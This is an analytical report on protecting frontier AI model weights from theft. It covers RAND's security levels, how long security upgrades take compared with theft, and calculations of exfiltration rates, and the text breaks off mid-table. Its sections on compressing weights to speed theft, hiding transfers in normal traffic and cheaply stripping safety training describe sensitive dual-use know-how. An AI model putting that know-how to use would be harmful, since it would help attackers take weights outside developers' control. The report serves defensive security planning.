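# Security upgrade time and theft speed after an unexpected jump in AI capability

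## Model weights, security levels and the timing problem

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts its training data well, and the finished weights encode most of what the model can do. Developers also use filters to screen users' requests, set limits on accounts and have staff look for misuse. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without them.

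Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation whose *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into), which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which are usable at once, with stolen research ideas, which help only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to train a new model.

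Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The effects of that training are in the weights, but they offer little protection after a theft. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 is weak by current standards, but someone who stole a stronger model would have the same full access to its weights.

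Model weights are files that developers keep in data centres, though Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting those data centres, noted that some researchers still had copies on their laptops. RAND assumes that the weights of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable of their day, take up terabytes. A few terabytes fit on a portable drive, but a transfer that large is easier to notice and block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise. This is one reason RAND concentrated on weights.

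Once someone has copied a model's weights, nothing the developer does to the original affects the copy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about a 186-page document from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a breach that did not reach the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use the restricted model Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the copy. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

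### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching security level | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive data |
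| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; mandatory outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee who already has access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; sensitive actions need several people's approval |
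| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even in use |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

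RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they prioritise most. The same intelligence service can therefore mount either kind of operation, depending on how much it wants the target. If a developer's new model turns out to be far more capable than planned, the developer may go from being an OC4 target to an OC5 target without any change in its own security.

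To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of reaching a set of weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each defence against a route in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that route. The experts rated eight of the routes likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may be unprepared for these routes.

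Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a strong attacker will have a way through some of them. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If a company has excellent software defences but keeps a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights, an attacker can steal that copy.

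The higher security levels are less certain than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 is best read as an informed guess about what would stop most state operations, since few outsiders have seen enough of those operations to check.

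In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible". Several of the required measures did not yet exist as products, and RAND thought that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, describes facilities for running finished models that could be built now with proven technology, provided that the operator accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits suit a government running one model for an emergency service, but they would be very hard to reconcile with the work of a company whose researchers modify and retrain models every day. For such a company, the 2024 assessment still looks right. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads,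 is among those working to close the gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI data centres need their own standard, one that takes researchers' productivity into account and that its authors can keep updating.

### Where developers stand now

AI companies do not publish their own ratings on RAND's scale, so most available figures are estimates by people who know the companies. Ladish, formerly on Anthropic's security team, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were "just finishing SL2" and on the way to a solid SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind.

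By 2026 the estimate had risen a little. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an analyst's essay, rates frontier companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4-type measures. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run and limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights (an egress limit). It enforces this limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

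The most direct evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which, as rud.is summarises it, limits the company's weight protections to criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about) are outside their scope, and the report adds that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. Anthropic cannot see inside its competitors, so its claim about them deserves less weight than its admission about its own defences, which is easy to believe because it runs against the company's commercial interest. The admission also makes "SL3" look slightly generous, since RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. *After Mythos*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, is harsher about the industry and judges most frontier companies vulnerable to highly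 capable criminals as well as states.

The leading companies are at about SL3, with gaps, and the estimates have moved by roughly half a level to a level in two and a half years. Different people made these estimates by different methods, so they don't support a precise rate. Anthropic's plans suggest a similar pace. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks, the central SL5 measure, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future", though it had put little of that effort into the matching physical security.

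### Upgrade latency, theft time and the exposure window

RAND's security levels describe how strong a defence is, but not whether it will be ready by the time the weights need protecting. Four quantities are useful for reasoning about this timing.

Upgrade latency, written L, is the time from a developer's decision to raise its security by one level until the new level works and has passed its tests. This takes months or years because a higher level can require new hardware, buildings and staff.

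Theft time, T, is the time from an attacker's decision to take the weights to when they have a usable copy. For someone already inside the developer's systems, it may be hours or days. RAND's OC4 operation lasts a year, but most of that time is spent getting in. RAND also notes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay undiscovered for years. A spy agency that broke in long ago for another purpose, and only now decides to take the weights, has just the last and shortest part of the work left.

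Warning time, W, is the time between the developer's decision to upgrade security and the point when the weights become worth stealing. It is zero if the developer decides only at that point. Anthropic gave itself some warning time in 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began putting stronger protections in place while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them, because it expected that a coming model might.

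The exposure window, G, is the period in which valuable weights sit behind inadequate security. It is whatever part of the upgrade the warning did not cover:

G = L − W, or zero if W is larger than L.

A made-up example shows how the four fit together. Suppose that the upgrade takes 360 days and that the attacker, once decided, needs 10.

- Day 0: a training run ends. The developer has SL3 security and expected a model for which SL3 would do.
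- Day 20: tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, which nobody had planned for. This is a capability jump, a gain larger or earlier than the developer's security plans allowed for. The developer starts an upgrade to SL4 the same day.
- Day 60: a foreign intelligence service that already has a foothold in the network decides to take the weights.
- Day 70: the service has its copy.
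- Day 380: SL4 is working.

Counting from the day of the tests, W is zero and G is 360 days. This understates the real exposure, because the model already had the same abilities on day 0, before the weeks of testing. The theft ends 310 days before the upgrade does. Halving the upgrade time would not have been enough, since the upgrade would still have ended on day 200. To stop this attacker, the developer had to finish by day 70. At the original pace, that meant starting at least 310 days before the tests, when it had no evidence that it would need SL4.

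More generally, if an attacker decides to act s days after the weights become valuable, the theft succeeds whenever s + T is less than G, assuming that the old security level would not have stopped the attacker and the new one would. When T is a few days and L is a year or more, T hardly affects the result, which depends mostly on how early the developer started the upgrade and how long the attacker waited. Finishing the upgrade after the theft protects the next model but cannot recover the stolen copy of this one.

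One answer is to start from a higher security level. A developer's precautionary default is the level it applies to a model before it knows what the model can do. RAND has suggested that developers might apply some measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. But RAND also warns that SL4 demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and a developer that applied it to every model would make those sacrifices mostly for models that didn't need it. How far should the gap between L and T raise the default?

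The other answer is to shorten the upgrade. A developer could build the slowest parts, such as shielded buildings and special hardware, years ahead, and impose the burdensome restrictions on how staff work only when a model needs them. This would cut its wait from the upgrade latency to the activation time, which is the time needed to switch on a security level whose slow parts already exist. The second question is whether that wait can become short enough to matter against an attacker who needs only days.

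## How long it takes to raise security

Both answers depend on L, the time an upgrade takes. Waiting for a model's test results might be reasonable if an upgrade takes two months, but not if it takes two years. There is no public record of how long any AI company took to move up a security level, but one can estimate L by timing each piece of work and finding out which pieces have to wait for others.

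A company can pass the tests that mark the end of L long after it announces a measure or even installs it. For example, Nvidia already sells AI chips with confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology a potential major improvement that was not ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026, in the first draft of their SL5 Standard. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a secure area in the server's main processor, and chipmakers' threat models left out physical attacks. A developer could buy these chips, switch the feature on and truthfully announce it, while a state able to tamper with the hardware might still get the weights. In the draft, they therefore ask developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, for example by checking that the host computer cannot read the protected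 memory.

The same caution applies to whole facilities. The SL5 Task Force planned to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs in 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a research-training programme that recruits people for the project. The recruits' work includes physically testing components at the data centre. Developers could learn how to build such a facility from a finished prototype, but they would know little about whether it could withstand an attack until testers had tried to break in.

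### Planning, software and staff

Deciding what to build takes time, though a good method can shorten it. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) planned a data centre to withstand attacks by a state, listing the losses it had to prevent before choosing controls. They give the benefit of agreeing on strategy first as two days instead of two months, but don't explain how they measured it. They also found that adding controls to a general-purpose design "has limited upside", which matters more for L. Their own design has fixed software, no network connection, a custom building and very few people on site. If they are right, a developer cannot reach the top levels by patching what it already has.

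The quickest upgrades are to access rules and software. A developer can cut the number of people who may open the weights, require a second person's approval and allow only approved programs to run. Anthropic's 2025 upgrade relied heavily on such measures. They need no new buildings or chips, so they might take weeks to several months, though this is only a guess. Disagreement inside the company can cause delays. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Cleaning up the software that surrounds the weights takes longer. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the codebases of leading labs can run to billions of lines.

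Redesigning the network takes longer because it changes how researchers work. The SL5 Standard calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Researchers could no longer write code interactively there. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Most of the time goes into rebuilding tools and habits rather than wiring. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks within one to two years, which suggests that the work would take more than a year.

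The best figures for staff vetting come from the US government. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported in 2026 that a contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance. Paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. A Secret clearance, one step lower, takes 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers vetting across the government, gives 148 days for the Top Secret group in early 2026, but that figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The council's target is 75 days.

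Agencies often let people start work sooner on a preliminary decision, which took about 24 days for the same group. Around 80% of new staff start this way, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary decision relies on forms, fingerprints and a few of the most productive checks. That may be enough for most jobs, but it is a weak defence against someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who is likely to have a clean record.

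AI companies cannot simply adopt the government's clearance process. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its engineers, some of them probably irreplaceable, are not US citizens. The SL5 Standard instead proposes five tiers of private vetting, with a questionnaire modelled on the government's and interviews with the applicant and referees for the top two tiers. The standard leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against a determined state. A company could probably finish its checks faster than the government, but with weaker results. It is reasonable to plan on one month for provisional access and five to eight months for a thorough check.

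### Buildings, chips and suppliers

The SL5 Standard's first draft covers only work that must begin years ahead. It adapts 43 controls, in ten groups, from the US government's general catalogue of security controls for use by AI developers. According to the draft, the slow items are facility construction, hardware procurement and building up an organisation's own abilities, none of which a developer can add at short notice. The aim is for companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and then activate it within six months.

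Chips are the clearest example of a slow security upgrade. Under the standard, AI chips should be able to prove their identity, deny access to the host computer, encrypt what they send to other chips, run only authorised code and resist tampering. Chipmakers have to design these features in before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. A developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later chip. Thiergart and colleagues say development takes "years" and add that nobody can gain influence over a chipmaker's plans retroactively.

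If the features already exist, the wait is much shorter. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The standard also suggests that developers might avoid waiting for the chipmaker by running only pre-combined sets of operations that someone has verified cannot leak data. This could save years but would require more engineering from the developer, and the standard leaves open whether it is feasible for training and research.

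The facility takes a long time to build because much of its protection is in its walls. The standard borrows from the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with radio shielding and filtered power to keep outsiders from reading the equipment's electrical signals. The racks holding the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to cut the power of an escaping signal ten-billion-fold. The standard calls for building in these protections during construction as far as possible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, also says that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way.

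Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years to build, and the very largest up to three. In its data on US sites, it assumes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to cover the interior, racks and network. Shielding would add to these times, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A developer might save some time by converting an existing building, an option Nevo wants the government to study.

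Nine of the 43 controls cover suppliers. A developer would list its suppliers, make them pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors, and inspect critical parts. It could start most of this within months, but replacing a supplier it does not trust could take much longer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) estimates that bringing AI supply chains back to the United States "will take years", and Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new leading-edge chip factory. Thiergart thinks there is no time to do this before SL5 becomes necessary, so other controls have to compensate. The standard compensates on links between sites by requiring two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

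One requirement has no schedule. The standard requires developers to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or hijack their models, but it also calls reliable detection an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, developers can isolate the data and have people review what the software flags, but they can't finish this part of SL5 because they can't show that the screening works.

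RAND generally advises getting one security level working well before spending on the next, because costs climb steeply. It makes an exception for an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years, which should identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start them alongside work on the lower ones. The SL5 Standard applies this exception. It makes sense for a developer that expects to need SL5 to order chips and design buildings while it is still working on SL3, even though these won't help it reach SL3.

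The last step is testing. At SL3, RAND expects an elite outside team to attack the developer's systems, with access to the systems' design and code. At SL4, it adds repeated automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. There is no published figure for how long this testing takes, and any serious flaw sends the developer back to an earlier step. It is also unsettled who should judge the results. The SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer approve its shielded rooms, but leaves open whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on guidance for AI data centres, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's alert, describes the document as a voluntary draft meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines.

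### The longest chain of steps

Several of these jobs can go on at the same time, so L is much shorter than their total. A step finishes at its own duration plus the latest finishing time among the steps it waits for:

finish(step) = duration(step) + the latest finish among the steps it depends on

L is the time when the last step finishes. The made-up schedule below is for a developer that needs a new shielded building and isolated network, and can buy chips that already have the right features. The durations fall within the ranges above, and times are in months from the decision.

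| Step | Range | Assumed duration | Waits for | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the design | Two days to two months (Comer and Young) | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| Tighten access rules and software | Weeks to several months (a guess) | 3 | Design | 4 |
| Vet staff | One month provisionally, five to eight in full | 8 | Design | 9 |
| Redesign the network and research tools | More than a year | 12 | Design | 13 |
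| Buy chips | Six months, or years if the features do not exist (Epoch AI, Thiergart and colleagues) | 6 | Design | 7 |
| Build the shielded shell | One to two years or more, including the fit-out below (Epoch AI) | 12 | Design | 13 |
| Fit out and install racks | About five months (Epoch AI) | 5 | Shell, chips | 18 |
| Test and repair | A few months (a guess) | 3 | Everything else | 21 |

The tasks' durations add up to 50 months, but the upgrade takes 21 because some tasks overlap. The longest chain of dependent tasks runs from the design through the shell and the fit-out to the tests, and only shortening that chain would finish the upgrade sooner. If the developer paid for a second vetting firm and halved the vetting time, the upgrade would still take 21 months.

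Suppose instead the developer spends heavily on construction and cuts the shell from twelve months to three and the fit-out from five to two. Building work falls by a year, but L falls by only five months, to 16, because the tests now have to wait for the network redesign. Spending more on construction would not reduce L any further.

If the chip features do not exist yet and take 24 months to arrive, L rises to 33 months, and the fast construction programme would save only three months. A developer in this position can do little to shorten the wait by spending more, since it depends on someone else's design cycle.

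### Comparable upgrades elsewhere

Google's overhaul of its internal security is a test of the estimate for network redesign. In January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers in an operation originating in China had stolen intellectual property from it (Ellis, 2019, *9 Years After*). BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the redesign to that attack, known as Operation Aurora. Google stopped trusting devices merely because they were on the company's network and began checking each user and device, an approach that later became known as zero trust. By June 2019, almost five years had passed since Google's first paper on the design (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019, *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*), which puts that paper in 2014. When Google announced that the rollout was complete, the security company Thales said it had taken five years.

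Google took about five years to change access for its whole workforce, even though it had money, skilled engineers and a recent theft to motivate it. An AI company that isolates only the systems holding its weights has a smaller job. But Google's change let employees work from anywhere, whereas an isolated network restricts the researchers who have to use it. The schedule's assumption of 12 months therefore looks closer to the bottom of the range than the middle.

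US security clearance times have fallen quickly in the past, but they have also risen again. The average time for a Top Secret clearance fell from 305 days in 2019 to 135 in the third quarter of 2020, ExecutiveGov reported. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the average for first-time Top Secret clearances rose from 2022 to 2025. In the council's figures for the fastest 90% of cases, the time fell again, from 220 days in mid-2025 to 148 in early 2026. Nearly all of that drop came from the investigation step, which shortened by 67 days. These figures are rough, because a 2023 review cited by GAO found that several of seven intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

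Clearance backlogs also grow when demand jumps. The investigating agency's backlog rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. AI developers could face similar delays after a capability jump, because several might need the same few vetting firms, shielding contractors and attack teams at once. A schedule that assumes immediate access to these specialists would then be too short.

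Software projects can also overrun badly. The US Defense Department has been developing a new IT system for vetting since 2016, according to GAO, and in 2026 the Performance Accountability Council still listed delivering the system's remaining capabilities as a priority. The project has already taken a decade, even though it needed no shielded buildings or new chips, but a large government programme is a poor guide to how fast an AI company would move.

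### Could AI agents and crash programmes shorten it?

Google's redesign and most of the clearance figures date from before AI agents could do much of this work. If agents can now rewrite software and find flaws in hours, estimates drawn from the 2010s may be far too long. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026 testimony from an industry body of AI developers, supports part of this argument. In a 2024 challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, on its own. Leading models' scores on a software engineering test rose from about 60% to about 80% during 2025, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that an OpenAI model had been used to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel.

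AI should speed up auditing and rewriting the software around the model weights, and testing the finished system for weaknesses. It could also do much of the coding for a network redesign. AI would help most at the lower levels of RAND's security scale, where upgrades consist largely of software and staff procedures.

There are limits to how much AI can speed up security work. The SL5 Standard requires testing and signing for every program that runs beside the weights, including code written by AI, and warns that attackers may design inputs to compromise AI code reviewers. Nevo expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, approve it and coordinate its rollout across critical systems.

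Crash programmes can speed up construction. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is typical. Epoch AI says governments or companies could save more time by spending heavily up front and starting on permits before funding is in place, although there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves. It still expects lead times for AI computing to keep growing. A shielded building would also need extra engineering and inspected parts, so 122 days is better treated as a minimum.

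The schedule gives a rough estimate that L falls from 21 months to 10 if AI cuts the software work and the testing to one month each and halves the network redesign, and the developer also builds at crash speed. This makes the objection a serious one for any upgrade that can use existing chips. The tests then have to wait for staff vetting and for the fit-out, which can't happen until the chips arrive. If the chips still need designing, L is 28 months.

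Nevo's plan for a national effort by government agencies and AI companies to reach SL5 would take two to three years. It includes small pilot facilities before any full-scale construction, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart wanted the work done in one to two years and thought the industry was already about three years late.

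## How quickly model weights can be stolen

An attacker has plenty of time to steal the weights during a security upgrade that takes 10 to 33 months, unless the theft is slow too. Theft time, T, covers four stages: getting into the developer's systems, reaching the weights, moving them out, and getting them to run on other computers. A stage adds nothing to T if the attacker finished it before deciding to take the weights.

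Nobody has published a full timeline of a theft of frontier weights, so any estimate of T combines figures for the separate stages. The first two stages resemble ordinary computer intrusions, which security companies describe in yearly reports, and the length of the third can mostly be calculated.

### Getting in, sometimes before the model exists

The first stage is usually the slowest for an attacker who starts outside, and it takes up most of RAND's year-long standard state operation.

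Access can come much faster when a new software flaw appears. In its Threat Hunting Report, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks that used flaws with published, working demonstration code. In the first half of 2026, 88% of these attacks came within 48 hours of the code's release. Fast patching can't prevent every attack, because some attackers find the flaw first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers start using a flaw an average of seven days before a patch exists.

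Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 incidents, traces 67% of them to compromised identities, mainly stolen or guessed login details. Most intruders therefore don't need a software flaw. The thief may have collected the login details long before anyone used them.

Thieves may also get their access from someone else, since some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a second group. Kutscher's figures put the median time between break-in and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools straight away. The 22-second median applies only to the 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations that involved this division of labour, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

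Spies tend to stay undetected for a long time. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so start with an employee's access. One family of malware, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't find out how such an intruder got in. These figures exclude intruders nobody has found yet.

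For example, suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's network on 1 March to read its email. The developer finishes training a model in May, and tests in mid-June show that it is far more capable than anyone had planned for. The service reads about the results in the developer's email and decides on 25 June to take the weights. If it stays hidden for the median 122 days, it is still inside the network at the end of June. The break-in may have taken months of work, but the service did all of it before the model existed, so T is counted from 25 June and covers only the last three stages.

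### Reaching the weights

Intruders can move quickly once inside a network. According to CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026), criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, data theft began within four minutes of entry. A later CrowdStrike report describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes.

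Those are close to the record speeds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents, and the fastest cases took 72 minutes from entry to data theft. These were the quickest quarter of intrusions, and the same group took 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Sophos reports that data theft came much later, about 79 hours after the start of an attack, but 84% of its cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so its sample has few companies like a leading AI developer.

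The companies also disagree about how much AI has contributed. Palo Alto Networks credits it with shortening attacks, while Sophos could confirm only one attacker's use of generative AI in its caseload, a fake video that the target reported. Kutscher likewise did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. But these cases are from 2025 or earlier, before AI models could break into simulated company networks on their own.

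None of these figures is about weight theft. In most of these cases the attackers took whatever they could sell or use for extortion, and ordinary business files are rarely as well guarded as a developer's model weights. At SL3, an intruder with one employee's password would still have to get past the copy-resistant software and the approval rules. There is no public figure for how long that takes. A few days seems plausible for a skilled team that already controls an administrator's account, and weeks or months for one that doesn't, but both are guesses.

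Two breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are closer to the case of interest. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and stores some of their data and models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives a dated account of the first breach. On 6 October, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials and began containing the breach. On 7 October, someone used compromised credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber had made available to its supplier. Uber's alerts never fired, and Uber cut the connection only on 9 October, after the supplier warned it.

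In the second breach, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) dates this attack to 23 October. By 24 October the intruders had reached the development machines and run their own programs there, so moving from the supplier's systems into Fireworks' own took about a day. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-news report, adds that Fireworks detected the intrusion that same day and saw no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

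In its first notice, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. On 9 November it disclosed that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). "Incomplete" might mean partly copied files or models still in training. These were not a frontier developer's weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a group that resells stolen access to AI models, so the criminals were probably not looking for weights, but they reached some anyway. About a month passed between the discovery of the breach and the disclosure that it involved weights.

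### Moving the weights out

The time to move a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for slower connections, and for smaller files in case the thief can compress the weights.

| Rate at which data leaves | 2 TB, uncompressed | 400 GB (five times smaller) | 125 GB (16 times smaller) |
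|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 5 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 2,000 days | 400 days | 125 days |

An attacker with unrestricted use of a fast connection could take the whole model within about an hour, whereas one limited to a gigabyte a day would need five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Egress limits are therefore an important defence, but they don't affect an insider who can carry the weights out on a portable drive.

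A developer that notices the transfer in time can stop it. In Sophos's cases, data left about 1.9 hours before anyone detected the attack. At 100 megabits per second, an attacker could move about 84 gigabytes in that time, which is 4% of a 2-terabyte model and probably of little use. At 10 gigabits per second, the attacker would have copied the whole model long before detection. A slower response helps the thief at all but the lowest of these speeds. An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took place over the weekend of 11 July 2026. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that ten days passed before Hugging Face learned where the intrusion had come from. In ten days, an attacker could move more than ten terabytes at a steady 100 megabits per second.

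### What compression changes

Developers often compress their models by a factor of two to four so that they run more cheaply. A thief might compress them further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tests how much further, and estimates how this would change the time needed to steal a model the size of GPT-4.

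Their attacker has already broken into a server and can read the unencrypted weights, so the estimate covers only the third stage. In simplified form, the number of days is:

T = (M × c) / D

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. D is the amount of data that the attacker can get out each day without standing out from normal traffic. (Brown and colleagues build D from three separate factors, and their T counts only the days of transfer.) If the developer has the same chance p of noticing the attacker each day, the chance that the attacker finishes unnoticed is:

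(1 − p)^T

The estimates assume a model of 3.6 terabytes, compression to 1/32 of its size, and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. D depends on what the service normally sends its users, because a thief can hide among more traffic when the service produces images or speech as well as text. With the paper's upper limits for D, the formulas give the results below.

| What the service sends | Uncompressed: days | Uncompressed: chance of success | Compressed 32-fold: days | Compressed 32-fold: chance of success |
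|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 6 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

The middle row matches the paper's main finding that compression could cut a theft from months to days. The success rates depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues chose because they expect attackers to keep their activity low. If the developer of the text-and-image service had a 5% chance of noticing each day, a theft without compression would succeed about once in 400 attempts, and one with compression about five times in six. Better detection would therefore stop a theft that takes months but would often miss one that takes four days.

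The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified. The model keeps the daily chance of detection the same however much the attacker does, though in practice a busier attacker would probably be easier to spot. It also leaves out the computing work that compression takes on the developer's machines, which the developer might notice, and hardware protections such as confidential computing.

The compression results are mixed. Brown and colleagues compressed two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), then gave them a limited amount of extra training to repair the damage. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, where random guessing would score about 25%. The size reductions below assume that each parameter originally takes up 16 bits.

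| Model | Reduction in size | Score | Loss against the uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
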